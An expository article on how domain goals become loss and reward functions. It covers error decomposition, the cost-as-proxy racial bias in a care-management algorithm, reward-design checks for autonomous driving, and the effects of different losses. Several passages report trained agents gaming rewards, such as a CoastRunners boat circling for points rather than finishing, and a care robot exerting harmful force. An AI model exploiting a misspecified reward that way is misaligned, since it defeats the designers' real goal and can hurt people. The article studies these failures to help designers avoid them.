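# Turning domain goals into loss functions, and what the trained network can then achieve

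## From a domain goal to a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce another number, the loss. A network that reads chest X-rays and one that forecasts rainfall can share most of their design and nearly all of their training procedure. Each network's purpose affects its training only through the data and the loss.

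The people responsible for such a system start from a domain goal, the outcome they want it to bring about, such as fewer deaths from a disease or a car that arrives without hurting anybody. A computer cannot evaluate a goal that has not been written as a formula, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. They build a loss function from the proxy, a rule that gives each prediction or behaviour a number for training to make small. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the equivalent is a reward function, and training tries to make its number large. Then they collect a training sample, pick a network design and run the training. The result is a network with fixed weights, which then responds to cases that were not in the sample.

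There are two gaps between a domain goal and a trained network. The first, misspecification, is the difference between the goal and the loss or reward that represents it. The second is the difference between what the loss specifies and what training achieves, and it would remain even if the loss expressed the goal perfectly.

### A screening test in numbers

Suppose a clinic measures one hormone in each patient's blood to decide whom to flag for a full examination. The disease it is screening for can push the hormone too low or too high. The invented figures below describe 1,000 typical patients, grouped into bands by hormone level. Within each band, the proportion of ill patients is the same at every level.

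| Hormone level | Patients | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 to 8 | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Above 8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The clinic picks a simple loss function, the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The test makes a mistake when it fails to flag an ill patient or flags a healthy one. The risk of a rule $f$ is its average loss over all the cases the system will handle, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)]$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the true answer, $\ell$ the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ the average. A rule that flags nobody makes 255 mistakes per 1,000 patients, so its risk is 0.255.

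The Bayes optimum is the prediction rule with the lowest possible risk, given the available inputs. When this hormone is the only input, that rule chooses the more common answer in each band, so it flags patients below 2 and above 8 but not those in between. It makes 40 + 35 + 40 = 115 mistakes, a risk of 0.115.

The decision surface is the boundary in the space of inputs where the correct output changes. With a single measurement, the space of inputs is a line and the surface is two points, 2 and 8. With two measurements, the surface would be a curve, and with the pixels of a scan, it lies in a space of perhaps a million dimensions.

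The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that a given network design can represent. Suppose the clinic's design has a single cut-off and flags everyone above it. Its hypothesis class then contains no function that flags both ends of the range but not the middle.

### The three errors

Excess risk is the risk of the trained network minus the risk of the Bayes optimum. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, trace the practice of splitting it in two to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part for training that stops short of the best fit. Write $f^*$ for the Bayes optimum, $f_{\mathcal F}$ for the best rule in the hypothesis class, $f_n$ for the rule in the class that best fits the training sample, and $\hat f$ for the rule that training actually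 returns. Then

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

The identity holds for any loss, because the intermediate terms cancel.

Approximation error is the extra risk that remains because no function in the hypothesis class does as well as the Bayes optimum. The clinic's best single cut-off, 8, misses the 60 ill patients with low hormone. The Bayes optimum would catch them but wrongly flag 40 healthy patients, so using the cut-off instead raises the risk from 0.115 to 0.135. Classical theorems show that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these results are qualitative. They do not give the accuracy of a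 network of a particular size.

Estimation error is the extra risk from training on a finite sample. The clinic has only some past records, not the table above. By bad luck, several patients between 7 and 8 in those records were ill, so the cut-off that best fits the records is 7. If 40 in every 1,000 patients fall between 7 and 8 and only 2 of those 40 are ill, flagging this group makes 38 mistakes instead of 2, and the risk rises to 0.171. The estimation error would be zero if training found the best rule in the class, which can happen with a finite sample and normally would with an unlimited, representative one.

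Optimisation error is the extra risk that arises because training stops short of the best fit to the sample. Suppose the search for a cut-off starts low, moves upward and runs out of time at 6.5. If another 20 patients per 1,000 lie between 6.5 and 7, one of them ill, the risk is now 0.189.

| Rule | Risk | Extra risk | Source of the extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimum (flag below 2 and above 8) | 0.115 | | |
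| Best single cut-off, 8 | 0.135 | 0.020 | approximation |
| Best fit to the sample, 7 | 0.171 | 0.036 | estimation |
| Cut-off that training returns, 6.5 | 0.189 | 0.018 | optimisation |

Designers train real networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The zero-one loss provides no such direction, because a tiny change in the cut-off usually changes no decision. Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth replacement for the metric they care about. Ideally the surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimizing it is guaranteed to minimize the intended metric too.

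Reducing one of the three errors can increase another. A larger hypothesis class lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error, because the same finite sample must be used to choose among more rules. More examples lower estimation error but take longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish projects limited by data from projects limited by computing time. When computing time is the limit, it can be better to fit more examples less exactly. They compared four training methods for models with a fixed, linear structure. The methods that update the weights using a single random example at a time were the best at lowering risk within a time limit, even though they were the worst at minimising the training loss.

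Optimisation error can also be negative. If the clinic's search had started high and worked down, it might have stopped at 7.5, before reaching the unlucky best fit at 7. The risk would then be 0.153 instead of 0.171, an optimisation error of minus 0.018. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that something similar happens in a simple probability model with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the model's risk grows without bound. If it stops at the right moment, the excess risk shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, though the stopping time in the theorem depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. Jiao and colleagues avoid negative values by measuring optimisation error on the training sample, where the best fit has the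 lowest loss by definition. The parts then no longer add up exactly to the excess risk, so they give an upper limit instead: excess risk is, on average, at most the approximation error, plus this version of the optimisation error, plus twice the largest gap between training loss and risk anywhere in the hypothesis class.

Brown and Ali show that splitting error into approximation and estimation error is different from splitting it into bias and variance, though textbooks often treat the two as the same. For a broad family of losses that includes squared error, bias equals approximation error plus a portion of the estimation error, and that portion can be negative. In one of their experiments, with decision trees of growing depth, the bias fell to zero while the approximation error stayed above zero, so zero bias did not prove that the model could represent the right answer.

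### What the decomposition leaves out

Excess risk is the risk above that of the Bayes optimum, which in the example still makes 115 mistakes per 1,000 patients because the hormone level does not fully determine who is ill. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the standard formula for this minimum error under the zero-one loss: $\mathbb{E}[\min\{\eta(x),1-\eta(x)\}]$, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability of illness given the input. For the clinic, that is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.115. A bigger network or more old records would not change this figure, but a second blood test might lower it.

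The loss of a language model has the same kind of floor. The basic training loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next, and no model can predict every next word. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) splits the loss into a term for the size of the model, a term for limited data and training, and a remainder, the "entropy of natural text", that neither a larger model nor more data and training can reduce. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) makes that remainder depend on how much preceding text the model can see, so the inputs set the floor here too. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates the uncertainty that more context could resolve from a subjective part that no context removes. It advises a firm that needs a loss below the subjective part to redefine the task.

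In practice the designer doesn't know $\eta(x)$, and estimates of the floor can be badly wrong. Ushio and colleagues describe a case with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Other researchers had asked around 50 people to label each test image after it was reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and used their disagreement to estimate the floor. The estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing network, which is impossible for a true floor. The original labels were in effect made from the full-size pictures, so these people had faced a harder task than the one used to score the network.

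The decomposition also leaves out misspecification, because every term in it uses the loss as given. The zero-one loss counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. The Bayes optimum leaves 35 ill patients unflagged and flags 80 healthy ones. If the doctors regard one missed case as being as bad as 25 false alarms, this amounts to 35 × 25 + 80 = 955 units of harm. Flagging everybody causes 745 false alarms and no missed cases, which is 745 units. By this weighting, the clinic would do better to skip the hormone test and examine everyone, even though that rule has a zero-one risk of 0.745 and the Bayes optimum has 0.115. Better training on the same loss cannot reveal this. The records may also be wrong. If "ill" means "received a diagnosis within a year", patients who never came back count as healthy.

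### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Standard descriptions of machine learning tend to overlook that a trained network may not fully achieve the objective it was trained on. An introductory text will describe a reinforcement-learning program as one whose goal is to maximise its reward, as if the trained program did exactly that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that satisfies the objective its designers specified. Formally, the assumption is that $\hat f$ minimises the risk over all possible functions, including any the network cannot represent, so the excess risk in the decomposition is zero.

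They reject the assumption because it holds only if all three errors are zero. In practice none is, because networks are finite, samples are finite and often unrepresentative, and training stops when time or money runs out. To illustrate the effect of an unrepresentative sample, they cite a vision model that had learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail when an insect appeared against a different background.

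The argument needs a small repair, because Maier and colleagues write all three error terms as non-negative, but optimisation error can be negative. Training can only return a rule from the hypothesis class, so the trained rule can't beat the best one in the class. Any approximation error above zero therefore keeps the total error above zero. If the approximation error is zero, the total can be zero only if the other two terms cancel exactly, which is possible but very unlikely.

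The assumption is true for some toy problems. If the laboratory reported the hormone only in whole numbers, cut-offs of 8.2 and 8.7 would flag the same patients, and with a two-cut-off design and a decent sample the clinic could reach the Bayes optimum exactly. The claim that all three errors are nonzero "in practice" is therefore a judgement about realistic problems, though a very safe one for a network that takes in images or text.

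The refutation does not establish how large the shortfall is. Ushio and colleagues quote figures in which an existing network got about 5 in 10,000 test images wrong on a two-group version of CIFAR-10, so its excess risk on images like those is probably no more than about 0.0005. The assumption is false there, but the shortfall is too small to matter to most people. General theory does not guarantee such results. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) cites a theorem that for every learning algorithm there is some population of cases on which its risk approaches the Bayes risk arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. Theory can also be too pessimistic. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that some networks in practical use are so large that the classical trade-off suggests they should be unable to learn at all, yet they do. Jiao and colleagues review proofs that bound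 all three errors together, but these apply to networks with a special parallel structure under a particular training method, so for most systems the shortfall has to be measured.

A gap that is small when measured by the loss may still be large when measured by the domain goal. Maier and colleagues stress that no limit on excess risk carries over to the domain goal, and they also argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose systems. The doctors' 25-to-1 preference is enough to support the first claim without relying on the second.

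A designer has to work through the chain roughly from the top, since a good answer further down does not rescue a bad one above it:

1. What measurable quantity will stand for the domain goal, and in which cases do the two come apart?
2. Which prediction has the lowest expected loss, and would the people responsible be content with it?
3. Do the inputs contain the answer, and if not, how high is the floor?
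4. What shape is the decision surface, and can the network represent it closely enough?
5. Can gradient descent make progress on this loss with the data at hand, or does training need a surrogate?
6. If the goal has several parts, or only people can judge success, how do those judgements become one number?
7. How far should training push that number?
8. How does the finished network do against the domain goal, by a measure other than the loss that trained it?

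## Choosing what to measure

The clinic's designers could start from a column in their records that showed who was ill, but most domain goals come without one. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everybody outside the car. A designer has to measure each of these and then combine them into a single number. Passengers, taxi firms, regulators, cyclists and residents all have an interest in that number, and the weight each group deserves may vary by region. Much of a drive's value also comes only at the end, which makes it hard to credit or blame the car's earlier actions.

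Even one attribute, such as progress, can be hard to measure well. If progress is measured as the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels.

There is also no agreed test of whether one objective is better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well an objective fits the interests of the people it affects. Informally, designers train a system on a candidate objective, watch how it behaves, and consider which part of the objective might have caused any behavior they dislike.

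Some outcomes are never recorded. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives two examples. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data cover only arrests and convictions. Hospitals want to know who needs care but often have data only on spending.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

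The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost was the label, the recorded answer that training treats as true. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers could see the software's inputs, objective and predictions, and could compare each score with the patient's costs and health a year later.

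The software predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a given score meant roughly the same spending for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

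The use of cost as the label explains this result. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on the likely reasons, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Even a network with zero excess risk at predicting cost would have ranked sick Black patients too low, because the target was misspecified.

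The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure estimates the effect of closing the health gap entirely, and no retrained model achieved it.

In a separate experiment to measure the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models, each with a different label but otherwise in the same way, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

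| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. A designer who compared only the models' accuracy might have thought the choice among them unimportant.

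Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Changing the label did more. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

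The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It comes from medical records, so it probably understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, as cost did. It also measures need, whereas the programme exists to produce benefit. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, but this assumption can't be checked with a label that measures only need.

Whether cost is a bad label depends on the goal. UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, runs a care-management programme whose stated aim is to reduce the use of care. In December 2024 the programme began selecting some of its patients by highest predicted cost. Cost is a closer proxy for that aim than for need, though a nurse cannot always prevent an expensive patient's expenses. The programme's investigators are evaluating the method using randomisation.

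More informative inputs lower the minimum achievable risk, but when the label is a proxy, this holds only for predicting the proxy. Predictions of the real target can get worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. Adding neighbourhood to a model would then improve its predictions of future arrests but worsen its predictions of future crime.

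They prove that leaving out an input can improve predictions of the true outcome, as measured by squared error. This happens whenever the input enters the model linearly and, with the other inputs held fixed, correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, comparing a cost model that used 150 inputs with one that used only the 128 describing current health, without past spending or demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the next year.

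A designer can rarely check a correlation with something nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, even if there are too few to train on. A small sample may also be enough to compare candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less biased label in the cost-and-need case using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

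### Eight checks for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually writes the reward by hand because there are no labels to choose from. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for such rewards. They tried the checks on 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 about reinforcement learning for driving, and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding or example in driving |
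|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for behaviour that should help, as well as for outcomes | Clear in 13 of 19 publications, arguable in 2 more |
| 2. Preference orderings | People agree that one drive is better, but it earns less reward | 7 of 9 rewards give a crash more than staying parked |
| 3. Indifference points | The reward tolerates more risk than people do | None of 9 requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
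| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained system earns reward by doing something nobody wanted | No catastrophic case; one racing car clung to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | Without a term for comfort, harsh braking costs nothing |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty plus a penalty for repair bills |
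| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the system performs well | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 publications |

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 shows a fault in the reward itself, and failing any of checks 5 to 8 is a warning. The ten publications were research projects, so the counts show how researchers wrote rewards at the time and provide little evidence about companies that now run driverless taxis. One publication was about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say road-safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

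### Rewarding the means

The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning advise designers to reward the outcome they want and leave the method to the learner. This is hard to do when the outcome is rare, because a program that starts with random actions may never reach it and so never receive a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps that should lead to the outcome, a practice known as reward shaping.

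The reward functions in the 13 publications favored cars that kept near the middle of the lane, overtook, steered straight or stayed in the same lane. These behaviors are usually signs of good driving, but each is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

The best-known failure of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are meant to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained to maximise the score. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) attributes such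 behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm".

One way to confirm that diagnosis is to test the reward on hand-written programs instead of trained ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the standard benchmark rewards for walking and crawling in simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained control programs, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. Training might have happened to find odd solutions, so the researchers also wrote two programs by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

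Rewarding a legitimate aim can also conflict with safety. For example, a car could save fuel by failing to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that when every term in the reward measures an outcome people care about and has the right weight, giving up some of one outcome to gain more of another makes the drive better overall. By contrast, giving up safety to stay in the middle of the lane gains nothing anybody wanted. Their argument depends on having the right weights, which are hard to find.

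Shaping can be made safe. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer gives every state $s$ of the world a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the potential in the boat race is minus the distance left to the finish, and $\gamma$ is 1. Each metre forward then earns one point and each metre back costs one. A boat that circles back to where it started has gained exactly nothing from the shaping.

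With $\gamma$ below 1 and no fixed end, the added terms cancel in the same way until only $-\Phi$ of the starting state is left. The scores of all behaviours that begin from that state shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this holds for all possible patterns of behaviour that share the same mix of starting states. Eight of the ten driving publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

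### How many collisions a reward allows

People find it hard to score a drive, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nobody would choose the crash, but it scored higher in seven of the nine publications that gave enough detail to calculate both totals.

For example, suppose a car earns +1 for each kilometre and −100 for each collision, with no discounting. On a 10 km trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, which is correctly less than the 0 earned by a parked car. On a 300 km trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 150 − 100 = +50, so the reward wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked.

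A reward can pass this test and still tolerate far too much risk. To measure the tolerance, take three outcomes: a crash, staying parked and a successful trip. Then find the probability of success $p$ at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here $G$ is the total reward. For the 10 km trip, $0=10p-95(1-p)$, so $p=95/105$, or about 0.905. That is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 km and the crashed one covers 5 km, which makes one collision per 100 km. The result is the same for any trip length, because the reward for 100 km of driving exactly offsets the penalty for one collision.

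Under this reward, a car that crashes every 101 km scores higher than one that stays parked. At that rate, someone who drove 15,000 km a year would have about 150 collisions. To require 100,000 km between collisions, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 100,000.

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with police-reported collisions in the United States. As a very low standard, they took the crash rate per kilometre of drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for drunkenness. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Under the strictest, driving still scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, or 74,000 times as often as sober ones. Police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would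 count as collisions, so the true gap is probably smaller, but these bumps are unlikely to account for a factor of thousands.

Lenient crash penalties have a practical purpose. A car crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for each crash is very large, the car may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they object to a permanently weak penalty because the right penalty depends on how bad a crash is, which does not change as the car improves. They suggest starting from a better driving policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

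### Tuning by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To study the effects of this practice, the researchers watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

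The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward had four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the creature is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added shaping. About 53% submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, so the behavior that earned the most reward was not the best way to avoid hunger.

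The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to rate each state separately. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the numbers are a reasonable ranking of how pleasant the states are. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a creature that stays beside the water collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 on every step until it drinks.

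Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward led to a score of 138,092 with one of these algorithms, while the submitted reward led to 1,031.

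A larger experiment without participants gave a similar result. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learning program performed the task using each one, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

All this evidence comes from one toy problem, and a single better result with any of the three algorithms counted as overfitting. Still, a driving reward has more than four numbers that a designer could set incorrectly.

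Trial and error also makes the two gaps hard to tell apart. When a trained system behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, since a flawed reward may happen to suit one algorithm. Reporting the total reward alongside other measures would help distinguish these cases, but only three of the eight driving publications that used reward shaping did so. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate when a designer tunes a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or corrects the true reward after seeing the system's behaviour and changing their mind about what a good outcome is.

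### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

A designer can also test a reward before training anything. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the way a person ranks a set of behaviours with the way the reward ranks them. A trajectory is one complete run, such as a single drive, and the set can also include gambles between runs. The coefficient is

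$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward and $Y_0$ the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Safe shaping does not affect it, because safe shaping leaves rankings alone.

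One of their examples gives a successful drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, more than staying parked. Suppose a safety official would rather leave the car parked than take the gamble, but accepts the rest of the order. The four options (success, gamble, parked and crash) make six pairs. The official's ranking matches the scores on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Changing the crash to −100 makes the gamble worth −1 and raises the coefficient to 1.

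A perfect score covers only the comparisons in the set. With the crash at −100, a gamble with a 1% chance of a crash is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so maximising the reward still means driving at a risk no official would allow. The set can reveal this fault only if it includes a gamble with a small risk, which amounts to testing an indifference point.

Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps designers. In 2025, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked rewards that trained well 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient, and 82% preferred having it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners had the harder task of adjusting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and ranked pairs of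 video clips. All the participants saw each clip's total reward, and six also saw the coefficient. Spacecraft trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

The difference was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. That persuaded the researchers to develop a smooth version of the coefficient that can train a reward directly from people's preferences.

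Any such comparison also depends on what the person can observe. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a simulated care robot trained to scratch a patient's itch, using a reward that an automated system wrote. The robot scored well on the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers watched clips of trained robots and rated how fully each had done its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple jobs such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for the care robots. The researchers attributed the lower figure partly to contact force being hard to see on video. Someone who ranks runs of a care robot therefore needs the force readings as well as the clips.

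## Working out what prediction a loss rewards

After choosing what to measure, a designer must decide how to penalise wrong predictions. This choice matters most when the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, because the network then gives the same output for cases that turn out differently. Suppose that under a certain weather pattern a rain gauge stays dry with probability 0.7 and collects 10 mm with probability 0.3. For each input, the Bayes optimum gives the prediction with the lowest expected loss, and that prediction depends on which loss the designer chose.

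| Loss | Penalty for predicting $x$ when the outcome is $y$ | Ideal prediction | For the rain gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(x-y)^2$ | Mean | 3 mm |
| Absolute error | $\lvert x-y\rvert$ | Median | 0 mm |
| Pinball loss at 0.9 | $0.9(y-x)$ if too low, $0.1(x-y)$ if too high | 0.9 quantile | 10 mm |
| Log loss | $-\log$ of the probability given to $y$ | All the probabilities | 0.7 dry, 0.3 wet |

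To derive the first row, write $\mu$ for the mean of the outcome $Y$ and split the error $x-Y$ into $(x-\mu)+(\mu-Y)$. Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]=(x-\mu)^2+\mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2]$$

The cross term is zero because $\mu-Y$ has mean zero. The last term is the variance of the outcome, which no prediction can change, so the best prediction is $x=\mu$. For the gauge, the mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 mm, even though it only ever collects 0 or 10 mm.

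Suppose the outcome is 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. The expected absolute error of a prediction $x$ between 0 and 10 is $0.7x+0.3(10-x)=3+0.4x$, which is lowest at $x=0$. Pinball loss gives different weights to predictions that are too low and too high. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the expected loss is $0.07x+0.27(10-x)=2.7-0.2x$, which is lowest at $x=10$. This is the 0.9 quantile, the smallest value that the outcome has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding.

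Which of these numbers to predict depends on how the prediction will be used. A water company adding up a season's rain needs the mean, because the means of separate days add up to the mean of the total. An engineer sizing a drain needs a high quantile. The mean is no use when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of the two routes runs into the obstacle.

Log loss, which is the basic training loss of language models, applies to a predicted probability. If the forecast gives probability $q$ to a dry day, the expected loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$. Its slope is zero when $0.7/q=0.3/(1-q)$, so the expected loss is lowest at $q=0.7$.

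A good forecaster can look bad when the loss doesn't match the prediction someone wants. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and reported each day's true mean. An optimist always said 5 and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97. Reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median price was less than half the mean.

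The pessimist won by a much wider margin on absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the outcome. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of business respondents used this measure. The measure favours low predictions. If a shop will sell 10 units with probability 0.7 and 1 unit with probability 0.3, predicting 10 has an expected percentage error of 270%, because the error is 900% when only 1 unit sells. Predicting 1 has an expected error of 63%. The ideal prediction under this measure is therefore 1, even though sales of 10 are more than twice as likely.

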